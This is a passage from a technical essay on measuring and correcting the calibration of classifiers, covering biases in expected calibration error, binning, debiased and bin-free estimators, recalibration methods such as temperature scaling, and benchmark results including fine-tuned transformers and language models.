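The website's ECE of 0.088 came from 1,000 messages in four bins. Different messages or bins would have given a different number. Small samples bias the ECE upward, and wide bins bias it downward. Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real classifier, so researchers check their measurements with theory and with simulations in which they set the true probabilities.

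### Why a calibrated classifier scores above zero

The ECE averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction, so lucky and unlucky bins both add to it. Take a perfectly calibrated classifier and a bin of $n$ inputs with confidence $p$. The accuracy in the bin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the average size of a normally distributed deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore about

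$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.8$ and $n = 50$ this is 0.045, so a perfectly calibrated classifier would get an ECE of 4.5 percentage points. Halving that requires four times as many inputs.

Using more bins increases the bias because each bin gets fewer inputs. With 1,000 test inputs, 15 equal-count bins and confidences around 0.9, a calibrated classifier has an expected ECE of about 0.03, so a measured ECE of 0.03 there is hardly evidence of miscalibration. For the website's four bins, the same calculation gives an expected ECE of 0.019, well below the measured 0.088. With 100 messages instead of 1,000, it would give about 0.06.

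The bias is smaller when the model really is miscalibrated. If the true accuracy in the bin of 50 is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the average measured gap is about 0.103, only slightly above the true 0.10, because sampling noise rarely reverses a gap that large. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers, treated the curves as the truth and drew simulated test sets from them. They also found that the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Comparing ECE before and after recalibration therefore tends to understate the improvement.

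The usual binned error can also favour the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling on each of the ten classifiers. The method with the lowest binned error was also the best according to the fitted curves for only three classifiers. This rose to seven with a version of the error that keeps adding equal-count bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next.

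Detecting small errors takes a lot of data. In a simulation with predictions ranging evenly from 0 to 1, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 inputs to detect a calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. (A classifier with mostly high confidences should need somewhat fewer, since its accuracy varies less by chance.)

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

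Suppose a single bin covers confidences from 0.8 to 1. Half its inputs have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.92, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.88. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the measured gap is zero, although every prediction is off by 0.10. More data would not reveal these errors, because they cancel within the bin. Someone who accepts the predictions at 0.98 would expect 2 mistakes in 100 but get 12.

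Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can never overstate the calibration error because, as with the reliability terms, merging groups can cancel errors but not add to them. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a case where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. All the confidences in this case are very close to 0.5. Within each bin, the outcome is always 1 for the lower confidences and always 0 for the higher ones, in proportions that make the average outcome equal the average confidence.

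They also looked for hidden error in VGG16, a real network that classified 64.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. After recalibrating it, they measured its root-mean-square calibration error on 25,000 images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. Chance can account for part of such a rise, since even a calibrated classifier of this accuracy would have an uncorrected error of roughly 0.02 with 100 bins. On CIFAR-10, the ECE also seemed to rise with the number of bins, but the intervals were too wide to be sure.

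No estimator can solve this problem in general. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states the limit precisely, and a simple example shows why it exists. Suppose that all confidences are close to 0.5 and no two are exactly equal. If every outcome is a coin flip, the classifier is calibrated. If each exact confidence instead always goes with the same outcome, in no discernible pattern, every confidence is off by about 0.5. A test set contains each confidence only once, so the data look the same in both cases. The mean squared calibration error is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them, however large the test set.

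Real classifiers are unlikely to behave so erratically, and every practical estimator relies on accuracy changing fairly smoothly with confidence. The alternative is to make the classifier return only a few distinct confidences, so that each is assigned to many inputs and errors cannot cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues' method does this by fitting a smooth correction, then replacing each corrected confidence with the average in its bin. With 1,000 recalibration images from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, its calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning.

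### Subtracting the upward bias

For squared gaps, the upward bias is easy to estimate. The squared gap in a bin is too large, on average, by the variance of the bin's accuracy. Meteorologists proposed an estimator that subtracts this variance:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left[(a_k-\bar p_k)^2-\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k-1}\right].$$

On the website's data, it lowers the average squared gap from 0.0085 to 0.0077. If nearly the same accuracies had come from only 100 messages, the result would be slightly below zero, and the diagram would not be evidence of miscalibration.

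Kumar and colleagues calculated how much data the correction saves. With $B$ bins of roughly equal size and a true squared error of $E^2$, an uncorrected estimate needs a number of inputs proportional to $B/E^2$ to get within 50% of the true value, while the debiased estimate needs a number proportional to $\sqrt{B}/E^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. At 100 bins, the debiased estimate therefore needs about a tenth as many inputs, ignoring constants. It needs fewer because every bin adds a positive bias to the uncorrected estimate, whereas the errors that remain after the correction vary in sign and partly cancel. The debiased estimate still measures only the binned error, so it misses any errors that cancel within a bin.

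A CIFAR-10 experiment compared calibration error estimates from small samples with the value on all 7,000 images. With 100 bins per class, the debiased estimates were much closer to that value than the uncorrected ones. With 10 bins, the results were mixed, though the correction avoided the worst estimates. The correction also affected model selection. To keep the calibration error below 1.5%, the uncorrected estimate allowed only 15 bins, while the debiased one allowed 100. The 15-bin model had a 13% higher mean squared error.

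The ordinary ECE has no such simple formula for its bias. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding simulated noise to the observed accuracies, measuring how much the ECE rises, and subtracting that rise from the original ECE. The corrected estimate was closer to the true calibration error than the plain ECE on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but the correction removes only part of the bias. In the calibrated bin of 50 inputs, the noise raises the average gap from 0.045 to 0.064, so the correction subtracts 0.019 and leaves a bias of 0.026.

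The best estimator depends on how well calibrated the classifier is. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated classifiers, while their own method of adding bins did better for classifiers with realistic miscalibration. Every binned estimator they tried was less biased with equal-count bins than with equal-width bins.

### The same biases in the Brier score's terms

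The reliability term is an average of squared gaps, so it has the same upward bias. Chatterjee and Barber calculate the term for a calibrated two-class model whose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With $K$ equal-width bins and $N$ inputs, it is about $K/(6N)$. Using one bin per 20 inputs therefore gives a reliability term of about 0.008 at any sample size.

Resolution is biased upwards too. Suppose half of 100 messages are about plumbing, and we split them at random into 20 groups of five. A message's group tells us nothing about its topic, but by chance some groups have four plumbing messages and others only one. The measured resolution averages about 0.05, a fifth of the uncertainty of 0.25. The biases of the terms cancel in the Brier score.

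These biases do not cancel in uncertainty minus resolution, the score that seems achievable through recalibration. Bröcker (2011), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, warns that this estimate is too optimistic, because we set the recalibrated forecasts to the observed frequencies and then score them on the same outcomes. If every group contains a single message, each recalibrated forecast equals its outcome and the estimated score is a perfect zero.

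Binning also stops the three terms from adding up to the score, and Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, found what is missing. Let $V$ be the average variance of the forecasts within a bin, and $W$ the average covariance between forecasts and outcomes within a bin. Then

$$BS_c = \text{reliability}_c - \text{resolution}_c + \text{uncertainty}_c + V - 2W.$$

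In a bin of well-ordered forecasts, higher forecasts go with more frequent events, so $W$ is positive and usually outweighs $V$. The bin with the cancelling errors is different. If it holds all the data, and the event is that the top prediction is right, the terms are:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0900 |
| $V$ | 0.0064 |
| $-2W$ | 0.0032 |
| Brier score | 0.0996 |

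Here $W$ is negative because accuracy was lower at the higher confidence. The within-bin terms add 0.0096, which is the hidden reliability of 0.01 minus the hidden resolution of 0.0004.

Stephenson and colleagues studied 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than usual. With few bins, the Brier score calculated from the traditional three terms exceeded the true score of 0.19 by up to 25%. They recommend including the within-bin terms in the resolution, which makes it less sensitive to bin width. This suits skilful forecasts like theirs, but when opposite calibration errors cancel within a bin, it would count miscalibration as poor resolution.

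### Measuring without bins

Two methods from 2026 don't use fixed bins. Chatterjee and Barber sort the inputs by predicted probability, multiply each input's error (outcome minus prediction) by the error of the next input, and average the products. For a calibrated classifier, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average to zero. In the cancelling example, an input near 0.98 almost always has a neighbour near 0.98. Both have an average error of −0.10, so their product averages 0.01, the correct squared error.

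On average, this estimate never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls only slightly short if accuracy changes smoothly. In simulations with wavy accuracy curves, it stayed close to the true value where the ten-bin estimate failed. But it is also noisier. For a calibrated classifier with 1,000 confidences near 0.8, its standard deviation is about 0.005, seven times that of the debiased estimate with ten bins. That noise would hide a real gap of 0.05, whose square is only 0.0025.

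Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, instead measure calibration error by trying to correct it. For the absolute error of a yes/no prediction, the procedure is:

1. Split the labelled test inputs into five parts, and fit a recalibration method on four of them.
2. For each input in the fifth part, check whether the method would raise or lower the confidence.
3. If it would raise it, record the outcome minus the confidence. If it would lower it, record the confidence minus the outcome.
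4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the records.

When confidence is 0.98 and accuracy is 0.88, the records average 0.10 if the fitted correction lowers the confidence, as it should, and −0.10 if it raises it. Mistakes in the fitted correction can therefore only lower the estimate on average, so an overestimate must come from chance variation in the held-out data.

Berta and colleagues tested estimators against known probabilities. They took the predictions of 344 real classifiers of tabular data, used real outcomes to model how often each class followed each prediction, and drew new labels with those probabilities. With two classes, most of the estimators that fit and measure on the same data overstated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. But an ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate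 as the new method's default version. With 3 to 26 classes, the new method was clearly the most accurate of five, though it typically recovered only about 70% of the absolute error and 30% of the squared error. Because the benchmark's true probabilities come from a model, their patterns may be rougher than real ones.

### Too many cells for the full vector

Binning whole probability vectors becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. A fixed rounding step is too coarse when there are many classes, because most probabilities round to zero and the small errors add up. With a step of $1/C$ for $C$ classes, there are 92,378 possible rounded vectors for ten classes and about 69 billion for twenty. The number grows exponentially, so with a real test set almost every bin is empty or holds one input.

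The difficulty depends partly on how we add up the errors. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_{p}$ Error* (2025) raises errors to a power $p$, where $p = 1$ gives the ECE. For any $p$ above 1, its algorithm needs only polynomially many examples to calibrate the full vector. Higher powers give less weight to tiny errors spread over many cells, so a low error with $p$ above 1 is a weaker guarantee than an equally low ECE.

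Kernel tests avoid cells by comparing pairs of inputs. For inputs $i$ and $j$ with forecasts $f_i$ and $f_j$ and outcome vectors $o_i$ and $o_j$, *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* computes

$$h_{ij} = k(f_i,f_j)\,(o_i-f_i)\cdot(o_j-f_j),$$

where the kernel $k$ is a weight that is large for similar forecasts, such as $\exp(-\|f_i-f_j\|/\nu)$ with a bandwidth $\nu$. The average over all pairs estimates the squared kernel calibration error without bias. If the classifier is calibrated, its expected value is zero. If similar forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction, it is positive. With a suitable kernel, the true value is zero only for full-vector calibration, so with enough data the test would catch the six-ordering forecaster.

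The paper's experiments used simulated classifiers with ten classes and only 250 inputs. Tests based on a large-sample approximation rejected the calibrated classifier at about the intended rate and had good power against two miscalibrated ones. A test that compared the observed ECE with ECEs from simulated calibrated outcomes, as consistency bars do, rejected the calibrated classifier too often.

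The kernel error has no natural unit, so a value of 0.01 does not mean that probabilities are off by one percentage point. The value depends on the kernel and bandwidth, and the paper leaves that choice open. The paper's tests that avoid large-sample approximations rarely detect miscalibration because their bounds are so loose. Comparing all pairs of inputs is slow, since 10,000 inputs form about 50 million pairs. Using each input in only one pair is much faster but noisier. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) develops other fast estimators and a simpler formulation.

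### What to report with a calibration error

An ECE means little unless it is reported with the number of test inputs and the number and type of bins, and preferably the count in each bin. It also helps to report the ECE that a calibrated classifier would get with the same confidences and bins. For the website, readers could then compare 0.088 with 0.019. Repeating the calculation with different numbers of bins gives some idea of how much overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within bins.

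Lane describes getting a confidence interval by bootstrapping, in which we draw new test sets from the original one with replacement and recompute the metric on each. For the ECE, resampling adds noise to what is already in the test set and pushes the estimate up, just as the simulated noise raised the calibrated bin's gap to 0.064. The interval can then lie entirely above the true value. A debiased estimate is a better starting point, and *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) bases its interval on one for the squared error of the $k$ highest probabilities. A p-value is no substitute for an interval because, as Lane notes, a large enough test set will lead us to reject perfect calibration for any real classifier.

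Evaluations should report a proper score, such as the multiclass Brier score, alongside the ECE. The Brier score needs no bins, and its average over a random test set is unbiased at any sample size. It also helps detect changes that lower the ECE without improving the predictions. For example, replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy can lower the ECE, but it makes the Brier score worse if the original confidences were informative and reasonably calibrated.

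## Experiments on classifiers trained with labelled examples

Softmax regression on fixed embeddings, the method Thumbtack's classifier uses, often gives fairly good probabilities before any correction, partly because of a property of maximum likelihood.

### What maximum likelihood guarantees

Write the raw score of class $c$ for training example $i$ as $z_{ic} = \beta_c \cdot x_i + b_c$, where $b_c$ is the intercept. Maximum likelihood minimises the log loss

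$$L = \sum_i \Big[\log \sum_j \exp(z_{ij}) - z_{i y_i}\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the true class. If we raise $b_c$ slightly, the first part of the bracket grows at the rate $f_{ic}$ and the second at the rate $o_{ic}$. At the minimum these effects cancel over the whole training set, so

$$\sum_i f_{ic} = \sum_i o_{ic}.$$

Each class's mean predicted probability therefore equals its share of the training data. The weights satisfy similar conditions. Suppose one entry of $x$ is 1 for messages with a photograph and 0 for the rest. Then the mean predicted probability of plumbing among messages with a photograph also equals the share of plumbing jobs among them. The entries of an embedding are rarely this simple, so most of the conditions concern weighted averages. An embedding of 512 numbers gives 513 conditions for each class.

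A softmax regression fitted by maximum likelihood also cannot be overconfident overall on its training data. Multiplying all the raw scores by the same number gives another softmax regression, with larger or smaller weights. Training has already found the softmax regression with the lowest training loss, so this rescaling cannot reduce the loss further. The same is true of any linear mixing of the raw scores.

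All of this concerns averages over the training examples, so individual probabilities can still be wrong. For example, plumbing might be likely for very short and very long messages but unlikely for medium ones. If message length enters $x$ as a single number, a linear score cannot fit this pattern. The predictions will be too low at both ends and too high in the middle, even though their mean is correct.

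### Overconfidence on new inputs

A correct model can also be overconfident on inputs it hasn't seen. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove this for logistic regression under these conditions:

- there are two classes, and the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution;
- the labels really do come from a logistic model without an intercept;
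- the fitted model has no intercept and no penalty on its weights;
- the number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together, with $d/n$ approaching a small positive constant.

Then, at every predicted probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1, the event occurs less often than $p$. For small $d/n$, the gap is roughly proportional to $d/n$. If $d$ instead stays fixed while $n$ grows, the gap shrinks towards zero and is about equally likely to be positive or negative.

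The proof uses an exact formula for what happens at prediction $p$. Let $w$ be the true weight vector, $\hat w$ the fitted one and $\theta$ the angle between them. Write $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the logistic function, and let $Z$ be a standard normal variable. Among inputs with prediction $p$, the event has frequency

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w\|\sin\theta\; Z\right).$$

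Noise in the training labels makes $\hat w$ too long and turns it away from $w$. Suppose $w$ has length 2, $\hat w$ is 10% too long and $\cos\theta$ is 0.95. Then events with a predicted probability of 0.9 occur about 85% of the time. Correcting the length alone raises that rate only to about 87%, because the fitted score still does not capture part of what determines the outcome.

In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence in every case, and more of it with fewer examples. They also ran a five-class softmax regression on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 3,072 raw pixel values per image. This classifier was overconfident with the real labels, and more so with labels drawn from a softmax model. The overconfidence therefore seems to extend beyond the Gaussian inputs and two classes that the theorem covers.

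I expect the effect to be small in many embedding-based classifiers. With 512 features and 50,000 examples, $d/n$ is about 0.01, the lowest ratio in the simulations. The effect is worse for rare classes, since each has its own weights but few examples to determine them. When there are more features than examples, some set of weights usually separates the training classes perfectly. Maximum likelihood then has no finite solution, and the predicted probabilities get closer to 0 and 1 the longer training runs.

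### Penalties on the weights

Most practitioners add a penalty on large weights to the maximum likelihood objective, such as a multiple of the sum of their squares (L2 regularisation). At the resulting optimum, slightly larger weights would still fit the training data better, but the increase in the penalty would outweigh the improvement. The classifier is therefore somewhat underconfident on its training data, which offsets its tendency to be overconfident on new data.

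Bai and colleagues note that the penalty generally reduces calibration error if it shortens the weight vector without turning it too far from the true direction. They also warn that the best penalty for accuracy may not be the best for calibration. A very strong penalty on the weights but not the intercepts makes the classifier predict the base rates for every input, which is calibrated but useless for telling inputs apart.

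The averages stay equal as long as the penalty does not apply to the intercepts. If it does, it shrinks them towards zero, and the model tends to give rare classes too much probability on average.

### When the class frequencies change

Frozen pipes can undo the guarantee without any fault in the training. Suppose plumbing's share of messages rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in winter, while electrical work falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and carpentry from 0.2 to 0.1. Plumbing messages still look like plumbing messages, but there are more of them. By Bayes' rule, if the old shares are $\pi_c$ and the new ones $\pi'_c$, the corrected probabilities are

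$$f'_c = \frac{f_c\,\pi'_c/\pi_c}{\sum_j f_j\,\pi'_j/\pi_j}.$$

For the dripping light, the correction changes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.77, 0.18, 0.05). It works only if the old probabilities were calibrated and the messages within each class haven't changed. It's also useful when engineers deliberately train on equal numbers of examples from each class, because the classifier then learns class frequencies that differ from those outside the training set.

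Researchers call this kind of change label shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the class probabilities for each input stay the same, and the same correction could make good probabilities worse. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) tests recalibration methods separately under the two kinds of shift. The method has to match the kind of shift, which one usually can't identify from the classifier's output alone.

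### Deep networks, older and newer

Training a deep network changes its representation as well as its last layer, and the network can often fit nearly every training example. Guo and colleagues linked this close fit to the overconfidence they found in 2017. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further by becoming more confident, and the added confidence carries over to test images that it gets wrong.

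In Guo and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors even as their accuracy improved. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network to make training easier, had the same effect on a six-layer network. Increasing weight decay, an L2 penalty, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy peaked. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown what causes overconfidence, but a possible clue is that late in one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same test images got worse.

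In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minimums at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss was a compromise between them. They therefore suggest stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, and keeping the temperature scaling in the final model. This gave lower test losses on three image datasets and most larger tabular datasets, but the results for small datasets were noisier. The same conflict appears when tuning the regularization penalty in logistic regression, so it isn't limited to deep networks.

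The link between newer networks and worse calibration did not last. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not rely on convolutions as ResNets do, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. They remained better calibrated than older designs after temperature scaling, and their calibration deteriorated more slowly when the researchers blurred or otherwise corrupted the images.

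Within most families, larger models still had somewhat higher calibration errors, along with better accuracy. The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. After temperature scaling, one ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters, but their comparison can't separate its effect from those of other differences between families.

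On four biomedical image datasets, Hekler (2025) found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. This ranking differs from the one on ImageNet, so good calibration there is a poor substitute for measuring it on one's own data.

### Temperature, vector and matrix scaling

Three common methods of post-hoc recalibration apply increasingly flexible changes to the raw scores $z$ before converting them into probabilities:

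| Method | Corrected probability of class $c$ | Parameters for $K$ classes | For 95 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\exp(z_c/T)\,/\,\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)$ | $1$ | 1 |
| Vector scaling | $\exp(a_c z_c+b_c)\,/\,\sum_j \exp(a_j z_j+b_j)$ | $2K$ | 190 |
| Matrix scaling | $\exp((Wz+b)_c)\,/\,\sum_j \exp((Wz+b)_j)$ | $K^2+K$ | 9,120 |

Temperature scaling never changes the top prediction. It raises the ratio $f_1/f_2$ of two classes' probabilities to the power $1/T$, and the result is above 1 exactly when the original ratio was. With $T = 2$, a class that was twice as likely as another becomes about 1.4 times as likely.

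Vector scaling can change the top prediction, which can improve or reduce accuracy. For example, if the predicted vector is (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), an intercept that adds 0.2 to the raw score for electrical work changes it to about (0.37, 0.40, 0.23), and electrical work overtakes plumbing. The intercepts also let vector scaling correct for changed class frequencies, since multiplying a probability by $\pi'_c/\pi_c$ is the same as adding $\log(\pi'_c/\pi_c)$ to its raw score. Temperature scaling has no parameter that can make this correction.

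Matrix scaling lets the score of one class affect the probability of another. It is a softmax regression with the raw scores as its inputs, so the guarantee about averages applies to the held-out examples. Fitting any of the three corrections to the training data of an unpenalised softmax regression would change nothing, because training has already found the best linear combination. The corrections help on held-out data to the extent that the classifier overfitted, was trained with a penalty, or was trained on data with different class frequencies.

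All three methods usually minimise the log loss. For temperature scaling, *Rethinking Early Stopping* fits $1/T$ instead of $T$, which makes the problem convex, so a simple search finds the best value. Matrix scaling has 9,120 parameters, so it can easily fit chance patterns in a small held-out set.

### Nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments

Papers that propose a recalibration method often test it on only a few datasets, with metrics that give conflicting results. *CalArena*, a benchmark by Berta and colleagues, runs the same tests on dozens of methods. Each experiment combines a dataset with an already trained classifier. The recalibration methods learn from the classifier's predictions on a validation set, and the benchmark scores the methods on a separate test set.

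| Classifiers | Classes | Datasets | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical models for tables | 2 | 104 | 832 |
| Newer models for tables | 2 | 30 | 314 |
| Image networks | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Classical models for tables | 3 or more | 65 | 520 |
| Newer models for tables | 3 or more | 8 | 84 |
| Image networks | 3 or more | 6 | 20 |
| ImageNet networks | 1,000 | 1 | 8 |

These add up to 1,791 experiments, 632 of them with three or more classes. The classical models include logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees.

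The main metric is the fall in the Brier score after recalibration. Recalibration can reduce only the reliability term, so any fall must come from better calibration. A loss of resolution raises the score. The researchers also report the log loss, accuracy and an ECE with 15 bins. They rank the methods by win rate, which is the share of competing methods that a method beats in an experiment, averaged over experiments.

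Structured matrix scaling did best overall with three or more classes. It uses the matrix formula but adds penalties that pull the parameters towards a simpler correction. The strength of these penalties depends on the number of classes and examples. Its win rate was above 0.7 on the classical models for tabular data and close to 0.95 on the image networks, where the uncorrected classifiers had a win rate below 0.2.

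The figures below are average reductions in the Brier score, multiplied by 100, and show how much recalibration could improve the forecasts. A negative figure means that recalibration made them worse.

| Method | Classical, tables | Newer, tables | Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.42 | 0.00 | 4.06 | 0.42 |
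| Vector scaling | 0.45 | 0.01 | 4.84 | 0.02 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.02 | −0.06 | −10.46 | – |
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | – |
| Equal-count histogram binning | −4.34 | −1.81 | −5.10 | −65.06 |

Recalibration made little difference to the newer models for tabular data. The best method in the benchmark, a smooth curve fitted separately to each class, improved the score by only 0.0003, which was less than the uncertainty. For the image networks, scaling with a single temperature achieved about four fifths of the best improvement. Ordinary matrix scaling performed very poorly on the same networks, which is consistent with overfitting. The benchmark omits matrix methods for ImageNet, where they would need about a million parameters.

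Ensemble temperature scaling performed best on ImageNet. It averages the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled probabilities and the uniform forecast, using weights learned from the held-out examples. Methods that correct each class separately made the ImageNet forecasts worse. They compared better with other methods when there were few classes, and on three-class tabular datasets the smooth curves outperformed structured matrix scaling more often than not.

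With two classes, the best methods were again mostly smooth logistic corrections. Classical models for tabular data improved so little that no method consistently beat the uncorrected classifier. General-purpose learners such as boosted trees did worse overall than methods designed for calibration, even with extra measures to keep the trees from overfitting.

On ImageNet, histogram binning with equal-count bins reduced the ECE by 2.8 percentage points but also reduced accuracy by 74 points, so the lower ECE was misleading. With ten bins per class, the top bin for a class holds a tenth of the images, but only about one image in a thousand belongs to that class. Even if all of those land in the top bin, the corrected probability is only about 1%. A typical image is in the top bin for around a hundred classes, so it gets this 1% for each of them, and its original top prediction can no longer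 be told apart from the others.

This is a failure of binning each class separately. The comparison did not include top-versus-all binning, which corrected the top prediction well on ImageNet in earlier experiments. The benchmark ranks methods by the whole probability vector, so the ranking might change for someone who needs only the confidence. It also uses fixed settings for every method and has few image datasets. The researchers developed structured matrix scaling themselves, but they have published the predictions and code so that others can check the result.

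For a website with 95 categories and a modest held-out set, I'd start with temperature scaling. If there were enough labelled examples, I'd also try structured matrix scaling and keep whichever method had the lower Brier score on data used to fit neither.

### Fine-tuned transformers against logistic regression

Text classifiers are now often made by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind language models, further on labelled texts. Unlike softmax regression on fixed embeddings, fine-tuning also changes the representation. *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration* (Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned small and large language models with logistic regression. The transformers classified texts better but were markedly overconfident. Even so, their ECE and Brier scores sometimes made them look better calibrated than logistic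 regression.

Fonseca and colleagues think these metrics are biased when accuracy is high, because the many correct predictions hide severe miscalibration on the errors. This argument has some merit, because when a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, and confidence can't exceed 1. Such a classifier with 95% accuracy can't have an ECE above 0.05, however high its confidence is on the errors.

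Suppose a transformer classifies 1,000 texts, gets 950 right and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.99. A logistic regression gets 800 right and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.74. The transformer has the lower ECE, 0.04 compared with 0.06. But its confidences imply 10 errors and it made 50, while the logistic regression's imply 260 and it made 200. Someone relying on the confidences to flag mistakes would be misled more by the transformer.

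The Brier score favours the transformer even more strongly. For the event that the top prediction is right, it is 0.049 against 0.164 on the halved scale, but nearly all of that difference comes from accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, raise the same problem with comparisons between language models and argue for controlling for accuracy.

I am less sure about treating logistic regression as a reliably calibrated baseline, as Fonseca and colleagues do. A logistic regression on word counts can easily have more features than examples, and then its calibration depends heavily on the penalty.

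### Testing the Balanced Brier Score

Fonseca and colleagues propose a Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of correct and incorrect predictions within each confidence bin. The transformers were substantially worse calibrated by this score than by the usual metrics, which is consistent with their calibration curves.

The most direct way to balance a bin is to give its correct predictions half of the weight and its errors the other half. If the score works like that, it has a serious problem. Take a bin where every confidence is 0.9 and 90% of the predictions are right. The ordinary Brier score for the top prediction being right is

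$$0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09,$$

and the balanced one is

$$0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.41.$$

Reporting 0.5 instead would bring the balanced score down to 0.25, even though 0.5 is badly wrong for these predictions. In general, a bin with confidence $p$ scores

$$\tfrac12(1-p)^2 + \tfrac12 p^2,$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. The accuracy of the bin doesn't appear in the formula at all. A bin at 0.9 scores 0.41 whether 90% or 60% of its predictions are right, so the score measures how extreme the confidences are.

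Equal weighting penalizes a classifier for being confident even when its confidence is justified. In the example with 1,000 texts, it gives the transformer 0.49 and the logistic regression 0.31, which appears to make the correction we wanted. But if we recalibrate the transformer perfectly, so that it reports 0.95, it still scores 0.45, which is worse than the score of the less accurate logistic regression.

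This objection applies only to equal weighting, and another kind of balance might avoid it. Under any version, a bin in which 90% of predictions are right should get its best expected score when the reported probability is 0.9. The ordinary Brier score meets this requirement because it is strictly proper, as Hoessly stresses. The calibration curves also show that the transformers were overconfident, so the evidence for this doesn't depend on the new score.

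High confidence on errors does not by itself show that a classifier is miscalibrated. If a calibrated classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9, it is 90% confident in all of its mistakes. A fairer test is to compare, in each bin, the number of errors that the confidences imply with the number that occurred. The transformer's confidences imply 10 errors, but it made 50. For a calibrated classifier of any accuracy, the two numbers would be about equal.

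The name can also cause confusion. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) uses "balanced Brier score" for the average of the Brier scores calculated separately on the two true classes. The forecast that does best on this score is the probability that would be right if both classes were equally common. If 20% of kidneys were discarded and we knew nothing else about a kidney, the best predicted probability of discard would be 0.5 rather than 0.2.

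### Training on answers and training on rewards

Overconfidence after fine-tuning also depends on what the training rewards. Supervised fine-tuning uses maximum likelihood on labelled examples, so its loss is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. Suppose the true class probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a model draws its answer at random from its own probability vector, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Its average reward is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 if it uses the true vector and 0.6 if it uses (1, 0, 0), so the reward pushes it towards certainty even when certainty is unjustified.

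Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improved language models' performance but made them extremely overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance less but gave much better calibration, including on data unlike the training set. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast, and found that a round of supervised fine-tuning after the reinforcement learning restored some of the lost reliability. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning raised the average chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one from about 81% to 88%.

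These results are compatible with Fonseca and colleagues' comparison of transformers with logistic regression, in which the transformers were overconfident. A proper loss encourages calibrated probabilities on the training examples, but a large network can still overfit them.

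## Experiments on prompted language models

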